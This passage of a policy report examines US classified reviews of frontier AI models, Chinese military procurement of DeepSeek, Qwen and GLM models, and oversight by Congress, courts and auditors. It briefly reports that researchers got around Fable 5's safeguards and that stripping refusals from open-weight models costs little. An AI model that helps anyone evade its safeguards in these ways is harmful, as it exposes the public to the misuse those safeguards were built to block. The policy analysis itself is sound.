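In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order divides authority slightly more than this suggests, because the Treasury and CISA share the work of designing the tests. But the phrase "such a determination," which describes what the director decides, could cover the threshold as well as each model. The federation proposes that the standards be checked by federally funded research centers, which already do classified work and don't depend on developers for money. It also proposes that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, publish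 criteria for trusted partners.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* goes further and argues that CAISI should lead evaluation, because a standards body working under public agreements is more transparent than an intelligence agency. Some administration officials also thought the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. However, the NSA knows far more than a civilian standards body about how states break into computers, and the best tests would probably reveal methods it wants to keep secret. This is a good reason to involve the agency and classify some tests, but a weaker reason to keep the criteria for trusted partners private.

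The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaking the order. Just Security argues that Trump would have needed a statute to lawfully make the process mandatory, and the order doesn't cite one.

### The unpublished framework

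The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official defended keeping the framework private by saying the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

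Most public information about the framework comes from anonymous accounts of meetings with industry on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several officials from different agencies take part in each review. Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewing models at that stage makes the results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

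The framework leaves out open models, so their developers avoid a review, and it states that it does not restrict these models after release. The government could do little at that point anyway, because it has no control over downloaded weights. But some of the strongest open models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those, because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. American developers of open models worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

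It is unclear which companies have joined the framework. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and other reports add Google. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. However, the White House announced no agreements afterward, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and has not published a list of members. In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, but it concerned their internal controls, audits and board oversight and doesn't establish that they joined the framework (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

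On September 9, a coalition of 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework but allowed that he could withhold truly sensitive parts. The signatories of the letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. They argued that a rulebook shared only with the largest companies could give those companies an advantage over smaller rivals, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). No release had been reported by early December.

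In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that the secrecy defeats the purpose of a review, which is to give people outside the company a reason to trust its claims about safety. If neither the criteria nor the results are public, people have to trust the government as well as the company. This is a strong objection if the aim is public reassurance, but the order's stated aim is narrower. It is meant to let defenders of important systems prepare, and a private review can do that. A hospital, for example, can install a patch without knowing how a model scored. However, the government also has not published how to become a trusted partner, which the hospital would need to know.

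### Is the process really voluntary?

On June 12, ten days after Trump disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, and researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that other public models could already do what the researchers had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

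While those controls were in force, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first released the model on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI went ahead with it the next day.

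The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes from these two cases that the supposedly voluntary program was really an involuntary licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the political left. It argues that OpenAI agreed to the limited launch with Anthropic's punishment in mind. It also warns, hypothetically, that a president could secretly favor a company his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. The center acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

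House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find unknown flaws and carry out complex attacks with little human help. Supporters of the order see a few weeks' head start for cyber defenders as a modest response to that danger. According to the Atlantic Council, a White House official told Politico that officials had used export controls only as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Developers also have their own reasons to release models slowly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before the government made any request, and in September OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first so that they could address vulnerabilities.

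The June 12 action probably did not contradict the order as a matter of law, though the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. The disclaimer covers only what its own section of the order authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Export-control law, however, may not have allowed the Commerce Department to suspend a commercial service for all foreigners. The Atlantic Council considers that law a poor fit because export controls usually target particular end uses.

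A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic suspended its models, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. But Altman's memo shows that the company would have preferred to launch differently, and it waited for approval.

The settlement with Anthropic is better evidence for the critics. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and to confine Mythos 5 to approved American organizations. Cooperation described as voluntary in the order had thus become one of the conditions for Anthropic to get its product back. Other companies could still refuse in principle, but none is publicly known to have released a covered model against the government's wishes, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.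 "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the two releases went in June and July, although an ordinary license would at least have known requirements and a way to appeal. Whether the term also fits the August framework is unproven, because outsiders can't see the framework's terms.

### Testing and use

Agencies test a model to learn what it can do, but a test of its hacking ability can also produce results they can use. If an NSA tester asks a new model to find an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system and the model succeeds, the agency learns how capable the model is and also gains a flaw it can use against real computers. The NSA could report the flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying on foreign networks. The June order sets up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing such flaws, but it does not require agencies that test covered models to report the flaws they find.

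The published order does not prohibit agencies from using an early model in their operations. It provides for government "access" without limiting the purpose to testing. The phrase "other trusted partners" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and those partners receive the model to use it. The order also directs CISA to help agencies obtain covered models for cyber defense where appropriate, but it does not specify whether agencies can obtain them before public release.

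The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and use, among other things, which officials were to write into the framework. They may have banned operational use entirely, allowed it only for defense, or left it to each company to negotiate.

The leaked details suggest some restraint on government use. A secure environment that logged every visitor would make it harder for an official to use a model unnoticed, provided that someone independent read the logs. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a striking concession by a company. The phrase could equally mean government employees, since the order calls for protections against insiders on the government's side. The second reading would limit operational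 use more. Neither account mentions a ban on operational use.

The reported use of Mythos Preview shows that a security agency can use a model that isn't publicly available. The NSA received it through Anthropic's own program before the June order existed, reportedly for defensive purposes. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was the closest thing to a public rule against that use, but it applied only to Anthropic, for reasons unrelated to early access, and apparently didn't stop the NSA.

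Ordinary law still applies to early models, including the limits on spying on Americans, and a company can set its own conditions before it hands one over. It is not public whether any rule specifically prevents agencies from using these models operationally. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that if governments were using potentially harmful capabilities that companies were still building or testing, "we wouldn't know". Nothing in the order requires the government to give up its access when the 30 days end, so an agency that began by testing a model could in principle keep it as one of the trusted partners.

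## How Chinese AI companies serve the military

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also uses AI built by commercial companies, but it doesn't have to negotiate with them as the Pentagon does. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, so the PLA can download a model and pay a smaller company to install it. The PLA's use of a model therefore doesn't prove that the model's developer works for the military.

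### Military-civil fusion

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian economy with the arms industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms manufacturers to make civilian goods as well (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*). Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping later made it central to defense policy. Xi wants the armed forces to use civilian technology, and he wants private bidders to put pressure on state manufacturers that have long been inefficient. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, though their goals seem unchanged.

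A Communist Party commission, which Xi has headed since 2017, coordinates the policy. Ministries, provinces and the PLA carry it out through purchasing rules, subsidies, industrial parks and research programs.

Chinese AI companies mostly serve the military by choosing to bid for its contracts. A PLA unit that needs software publishes a request for proposals, usually with a description, a budget, a deadline and conditions for bidders. Companies submit bids, and the unit later publishes a notice naming the winner. Companies that ignore the request face no penalty. The rewards for bidding can be large, because a first public contract may lead to privately awarded ones with better profit margins than civilian sales. Registered suppliers also get subsidies and prestige. RUSI, a British defense think tank, cites an analysis of how incentives, certifications and procurement platforms systematically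 turn commercial technology companies into military suppliers.

Universities also bring civilian researchers into military work. Seven public universities under the industry ministry, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, have done weapons research for decades. Other universities are also state institutions but have more choice about military work. Tsinghua University, where the AI developer Zhipu began, has cooperation agreements with two state aerospace and missile companies, and it won seven AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15, and its projects included tracking fast-moving targets and generating designs for underwater drones, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal investigation. Companies can also set up joint laboratories with arms manufacturers.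 In 2018, Baidu set one up with an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group to work on command and control. These laboratories give company engineers regular contact with military problems.

The Communist Party has more direct access to companies through Party organizations inside them. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three Party members work, and company law obliges employers to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee helps set the company's direction. In a private one, it is supposed to ensure that the company follows the law and Party policy, but it has no general legal power to overrule the board. A private developer therefore has to accept the committee, but no rule on Party committees requires it to sell to the PLA. Officials can still use the committee to make their wishes known.

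China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Military intelligence is among the agencies that can ask for this help. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. An intelligence officer would have a strong legal basis for demanding a developer's chat records, or help using a model to sort stolen documents. The law is a much weaker basis for demanding help with weapons development, since building a targeting system for drones isn't obviously intelligence work. A separate law on defense mobilization lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities, but only after it has ordered a mobilization.

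None of these laws plainly requires an AI company to bid for a weapons project in peacetime. A company may still find it hard to refuse, because it depends on the government for approval and financial support. Regulators must approve chatbots before their public release. According to House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, China's leading developers are also making heavy losses, which they can sustain partly because of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. A company in that position might treat an invitation to bid as an instruction, even though its bid would look voluntary to outsiders.

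### Models that need no contract

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights. Alibaba's Qwen models had the most adapted versions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with more than 100,000.

A PLA unit can use an open-weight model without its maker knowing. Someone downloads the weights and carries them to a network with no internet connection, where engineers can adapt the model to military documents and connect it to the staff's software. In May 2026, the PLA asked for comments on a project in which DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax models would have to run this way, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of the House report.

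Removing the developer's safeguards is also cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for Zhipu's latest model at a few thousand dollars in computing. OpenAI says it rejected a Pentagon request for "minimal refusal rates", but a Chinese developer that has published its model's weights can't stop the military from removing the refusals.

License terms are the only remaining control on military use, and they are weak. DeepSeek's license prohibited any military use of its models up to the first release of V3 in December 2024. A month later, it released R1, the model that made it famous, under a standard software license with no such restriction. There is no evidence that DeepSeek made the change to benefit the PLA, and many software developers prefer the standard license because it is simple. The earlier ban would have been almost impossible to enforce against the PLA, because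 DeepSeek would have had to sue its own country's military.

American developers can't fully prevent the Chinese military from using their models either. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, judged it very likely that the PLA was using foreign language models, including Meta's Llama, whose terms had banned military use. Closed models are harder to obtain, but their outputs can be used to train other models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. This technique, called distillation, produces a smaller model that imitates some of the larger one's abilities and can run on modest computers. A military paper that uses a DeepSeek model is weak evidence that DeepSeek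 works for the PLA, just as these papers are weak evidence that OpenAI does.

The PLA could still gain from dealing with the developer, because published weights don't come with the developer's engineers, its unpublished training methods or the next model. The arrangement also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If companies stopped releasing their best weights, the PLA would have to get them from the companies directly, and its relationship with them would become more like the Pentagon's with OpenAI.

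### Who wins military AI contracts

The PLA's award notices are the best evidence of who sells it AI, because each one records a purchase that a unit had decided to make. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They focused on the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243, or 72 percent, were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. These 243 companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

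State-owned companies, however, received about 63 percent of the recorded contract value that went to the 338 organizations, while the newer private suppliers received about 26 percent. The state-owned companies' average contract was worth about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for companies that reported no state ownership. Eleven of the 15 most frequent contract winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. A few private companies have sold the PLA complete military systems. In one of the first known cases, Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, supplied the PLA Rocket Force with a combat drone.

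The sample contains no classified contracts and is missing some notices from early 2023. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies said about their own ownership, so a company with hidden state investors would count as private. They also defined AI broadly enough to include drones, robots and virtual-reality equipment. iFlytek Digital, an offshoot of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won 20 contracts, the most of any private company in the sample.

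For frontier models, the most important limit is that the sample ends in December 2024, just before R1 made DeepSeek the obvious Chinese model to request. The sample shows that the PLA was buying AI from many young private companies but reveals little about the developers of the most capable models.

### Requests for DeepSeek and Qwen

Evidence about DeepSeek and Qwen comes mainly from requests for proposals, which show what a military unit wanted but often not what it received. In a review republished by Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen. Reuters could not confirm that the PLA received the packs of AI-powered robot dogs it requested in November 2024 to scout for threats and clear explosives, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the story. DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's defense ministry did not reply to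 Reuters' questions.

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, counted dozens of documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek (Cheung and Lau, 2025, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*). Reuters could not verify all the tenders the foundation had seen. Private companies won most of the contracts to build these tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer company with clearance for classified work, whose equipment uses mainly Huawei chips. DeepSeek doesn't need to be a party to such a contract, because 100 Trust can install the published model itself.

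FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that the PLA was using DeepSeek for non-combat support. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests from later in 2025 onward for translation, flight-path analysis, propaganda and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bans from export to China, to run Qwen and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. The DeepSeek model was probably built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, because DeepSeek's only model of that size at the time was.

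The House committees added more recent examples in November 2026. In January the PLA had sought servers for a command system that would work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. A notice from July 10 called for DeepSeek in a cyber range, a practice network for hacking and defense, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice for a cyber range in Anhui Province. The notices may concern the same project, or one unit may have copied another's specifications. Either way, counting notices can exaggerate the number of separate systems. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

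A few products have gone beyond the request stage. In February 2025, the state arms manufacturer Norinco unveiled a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek that could drive itself at 50 kilometers per hour on support missions, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Communist Party officials promoted it as an early showcase for Chinese AI. The unveiling doesn't show how much of the driving depended on DeepSeek or whether the PLA has bought any of the vehicles.

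Patents and academic papers are even weaker evidence, because researchers can describe a system that nobody has built. In a patent application filed in December 2024, a state-owned defense institute proposed training a military language model on five kinds of intelligence, including satellite images and reports from human sources. The application shows little beyond what the institute's researchers were considering at the time.

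### Accusations against the developers

There is much less public evidence that the developers themselves help the PLA, and most of it comes from the US government. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the PLA and related organizations. Those records are equally consistent with willing support and with units asking contractors to install a free model. DeepSeek has not publicly answered the charge in detail.

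In October 2026, the United States barred its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products. China's foreign and commerce ministries protested, and the commerce ministry called national security a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

The accusations against Alibaba are more specific. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had given the PLA customer data and technical help with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claims, which Alibaba called false. They concern Alibaba's services rather than its Qwen models. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which already included Tencent. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military*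 (2026) notes that the list has few immediate legal effects but can restrict Pentagon contracts and research funding, and deters investors.

A company can be on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies without being under military control. Congress told the Pentagon to also include companies that had contributed to China's defense industry, and the list now has 188 entries, according to Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*. The Pentagon listed the drug-research company WuXi AppTec, for example, partly because it is "indirectly affiliated" with a defense industry agency. Alibaba sued in a California federal court, arguing that the Pentagon had no factual basis for listing it and had used an unfair process. Its spokesperson told Global Times that the company was neither a military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (*Alibaba sues US defense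 department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Baidu also rejects its listing.

The public case is strongest against Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department restricted what American companies can sell Zhipu by adding it to the Entity List, because it said the company's research advanced China's military modernization. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The House committees have since found a PLA notice from October 2024 that called for GLM models on a military office network. They also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026.

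These visits would involve the company itself, unlike a request for a model. But the committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and they did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have been there to arrange a purchase, ask for help with hacking, or check the company's own security. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

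### Close integration or a slow buyer

Some analysts think China's commercial AI industry is already closely tied to its armed forces. In their view, the state has made military work attractive and refusal risky, so it doesn't need to give many orders. Cheung and Lau write that DeepSeek is moving deeper into the Party-state's orbit and that, given military-civil fusion, the PLA's use of its models was "only ever a matter of time". McFaul and Bresnick argue more narrowly that the best Chinese models come from commercial laboratories and the PLA is adopting them, so whatever speeds up those laboratories also strengthens the PLA, even if their developers have no contact with it.

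There is also a good deal of evidence that the PLA is a slower and more hesitant buyer. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviewed more than 9,000 PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 and found none for a major weapons system. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for trials that the PLA thought might fail. The requests don't show which projects produced anything useful. Many also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years. Such a rule would have excluded DeepSeek, founded in 2023, until 2026.

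State-owned manufacturers are still protected from competition for major weapons, and private suppliers face high barriers. The PLA also sometimes has reason to distrust suppliers. It barred 100 Trust, which won the large DeepSeek contract, from military procurement for a year because the company had submitted falsified bidding documents.

Chinese military researchers also have doubts about the models. Experts at a PLA artillery academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small drones, and that the more compact V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other researchers worried about small test samples and about attackers exploiting an open model. But Probasco and colleagues point out that the PLA doesn't fully trust its officers' decisions, which makes software that advises them more appealing. The PLA might therefore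 rely heavily on such software before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

The two camps disagree more about how much to infer from the documents than about the documents themselves. Integration is well documented for drones, speech recognition and other products that private companies sell directly to the PLA. For frontier models, the documents show that many units want them and that contractors are being paid to install some of them, but not that the models have changed how the PLA plans or fights. Test results, delivery records or detailed accounts of military exercises would help settle the question, but the PLA rarely publishes them.

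The view that the PLA is a hesitant buyer may also soon be out of date. A contractor that has built a secure system around one DeepSeek model can switch to the next one without negotiating with anyone, and the models are improving fast. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's latest model the best at hacking of any open-weight model released so far. Tenders from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of what a PLA cyber unit could do with it.

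### Refusal, publicity and the courts

An American company can refuse military work, though it may face consequences, as Anthropic did. The US government's main power to compel it is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic but didn't. A Chinese company can decline to bid for a contract, but it can't lawfully refuse a valid request to help with intelligence work. If it has published its model's weights, refusing also achieves much less, because the PLA already has the model.

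Refusing the government in public is riskier in China than in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive published his objections during negotiations. No leading Chinese AI developer is known to have done anything similar. Executives remember that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in October 2020, and that within two weeks the authorities halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group. A developer that refused an intelligence request would also have to keep the request secret.

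Chinese companies can deny serving the military, as Alibaba did in a Party-run newspaper. But a denial aimed at Washington doesn't hurt a company's standing with the Chinese government. The robot maker Unitree came closer to a public refusal in 2022, when it signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics and other companies opposing the arming of their robots. Chinese state media later showed armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills. Unitree did not respond when Reuters asked about its work with the PLA.

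American courts can rule against the government on military matters. A federal court in California did so in Anthropic's case, although an appeals court upheld a separate measure against the company. Alibaba filed its complaint about the Pentagon in the same California district. Chinese courts also hear suits against government agencies, and plaintiffs sometimes win disputes over land or permits. But the law on such suits bars challenges to acts of state in national defense, and the courts operate under Party leadership. A developer that sued to resist a demand from the PLA would therefore have almost no chance of winning.

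## Who outside the executive can check these uses

To check an agency's use of AI, an outsider needs information about that use and some power over the agency, and few American institutions have both. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because the government had openly told agencies and contractors to stop dealing with it. People whose messages a model has read, or whose house a model has put on a target list, will rarely have such plain evidence.

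### Congress

Congress can forbid a use by statute, refuse to pay for it, or make officials testify about it. Members of the armed services and intelligence committees can also receive classified briefings. Since 2024, however, Congress has mostly used the annual defense authorization act to ask the Pentagon for information.

Congress has asked most persistently about autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace how the requirements grew. The act for 2024 makes the Pentagon brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons. The act for 2025 adds yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under the act for 2026, the Pentagon must also notify the committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive. The unclassified notice must give the reason,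 the weapon and the expected duration, though other details can go in a classified annex. The committees therefore learn of a waiver after it has taken effect, and the Pentagon doesn't have to tell them if it lasts longer than expected.

Frontier models mostly fall outside these rules because they are not weapons. The main provision for them is section 1533 of the 2026 act, which requires a Pentagon team to write a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major systems by January 2028. Hegseth's 30-day rule could bring in many new models before then. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it is no longer in research or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a hacking model used by 50 specialists would not, although it could do far more harm.

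The same act created a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for much more advanced AI. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and the committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the Pentagon had done so, though the law doesn't require an announcement. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. The act also requires each intelligence agency to track how well and how safely its AI works, according to Lawfare. The act's most direct prohibition is on Chinese products such as DeepSeek, and it bans no particular use of an American model.

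#### The bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 goes much further. As the Arms Control Association describes it, operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, step in and shut it down. The system would keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses. Investigators could examine these records after a bad strike. The draft would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, which would turn a presidential policy into law. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several Democratic bills.

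The House version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous systems. The update would have to include procedures for identifying the human commanders who authorize, supervise and end each use of force. A summary from the House Armed Services Committee also lists a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

None of this had become law by mid-September. The House passed its bill 216–212 on July 22, but a 50–46 Senate vote failed to bring the committee's version to the floor, according to POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability. POGO expected the two chambers to negotiate a final text anyway.

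Members of Congress have also introduced narrower measures. The text of S. 4656 published by the U.S. Congress covers any "contract, task order, delivery order, or other agreement" for supplying, hosting or fine-tuning a model. That would include the prototype agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. Representative Valerie Foushee filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) on the risks of military AI, including domestic surveillance and targeting without meaningful human control.

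Congress came close to restricting surveillance before most of the contracts existed. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying Americans' location records and similar data without a court order, but the Senate never took up the bill. The same month, a House amendment requiring a warrant to search Americans' messages in foreign intelligence databases failed on a 212-212 tie. If the bill had become law, a contract allowing "any lawful use" would permit much less than it does today.

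#### Letters and hearings

Members of Congress often question the executive by letter when they can't pass a bill. In September 2025, two months after xAI's Grok chatbot praised Hitler, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth how the company had won its $200 million award. The House Armed Services Committee had already adopted an amendment by Representative Sara Jacobs about the four frontier AI awards, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. In July 2026, Warren was still complaining that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about its newer agreements.

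Some letters try to influence a decision before officials make it. A week after President Trump ordered an update of the autonomous weapons directive, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked in March to be briefed within 60 days on the advanced-AI committee. Officials can ignore such requests with little consequence. A committee can subpoena documents, but normally only if its majority agrees, and most of the critical letters in 2025 and 2026 came from Democrats, who were in the minority in both chambers.

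Officials testify on the record at congressional hearings, but anything classified moves to a closed session, and members can't repeat what they hear there. Relations between lawmakers and the Pentagon are also poor. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between them.

### The courts

A judge can order an agency to stop, but federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, meaning people who can show that the conduct has harmed them or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls lacked standing because they couldn't prove that it was. AI makes standing even harder to prove, because someone who knows that an agency holds their data may have no way of learning that a model has searched it.

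Courts can dismiss a lawsuit to protect state secrets even when the plaintiff has good evidence. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, persuaded an appeals court that it had standing to challenge the NSA's interception of internet traffic, but in 2021 the court dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets. Relatives of people killed in military strikes have also failed in court. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a suit over a drone strike in Yemen, ruling that the choice of targets belongs to the elected branches. A court would probably also refuse to hear a suit from a family that suspected an AI model of wrongly selecting their house as a target.

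Criminal defendants sometimes succeed in challenging surveillance, because prosecutors must tell them about certain kinds of it. Agron Hasbajrami, whom the FBI arrested in 2011, won a ruling in December 2024 that agents had violated the Constitution by searching for his messages among intercepted ones without a warrant, though the judge still allowed the evidence. The ruling came 13 years after his arrest, and agencies may use many generations of an AI model in that time.

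The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews some surveillance programs in secret and approves the rules for handling the information they collect. It could ask how an agency applies AI to that information, but it usually hears only from the government and has no authority over data that agencies buy from brokers.

Companies are better placed to sue because they know what the government has done to them. The rulings on Anthropic show that judges differ widely in how far they defer to the Pentagon on security. Both courts decided how the government may treat a supplier, and neither examined whether the military had used Claude properly.

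### Inspectors general, the GAO and the privacy board

Large agencies have an inspector general, an internal investigator who can demand records and who reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general could ask for the prompts that staff sent to a model and compare them with the contract, while outsiders have no comparable access. But the defense secretary can halt an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence, where frontier models matter most, if he explains the decision to Congress.

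The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

The Pentagon inspector general's office kept working under an acting chief. In December 2025 it published a critical report on Defense Secretary Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen, although Hegseth had declined to be interviewed. The office can evidently still embarrass a defense secretary, but it is less clear whether it would look as hard at a classified AI program, which the secretary can bar it from examining.

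The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and its head serves a 15-year term that the president can't cut short. Its October 2026 report on Pentagon AI projects is among the few public findings by an official body on how the military handles AI. In it, officials admitted that such projects don't always follow the department's guidelines. The GAO can recommend changes but not order them, and intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget almost in half, but Congress kept it roughly level.

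Congress created the five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programs and gave it access to classified files. Much of what the public knows about NSA surveillance comes from the board's past reports. It held a forum on AI in counterterrorism in July 2024. Six months later Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few to open an investigation or adopt a report. A judge ordered two of the three reinstated in May 2025, but an appeals court put the order on hold. The board could only advise, and its remit never covered targeting in a conventional war, but it was the only body outside the agencies dedicated to examining how secret programs affect ordinary Americans.

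### The Pentagon's test office

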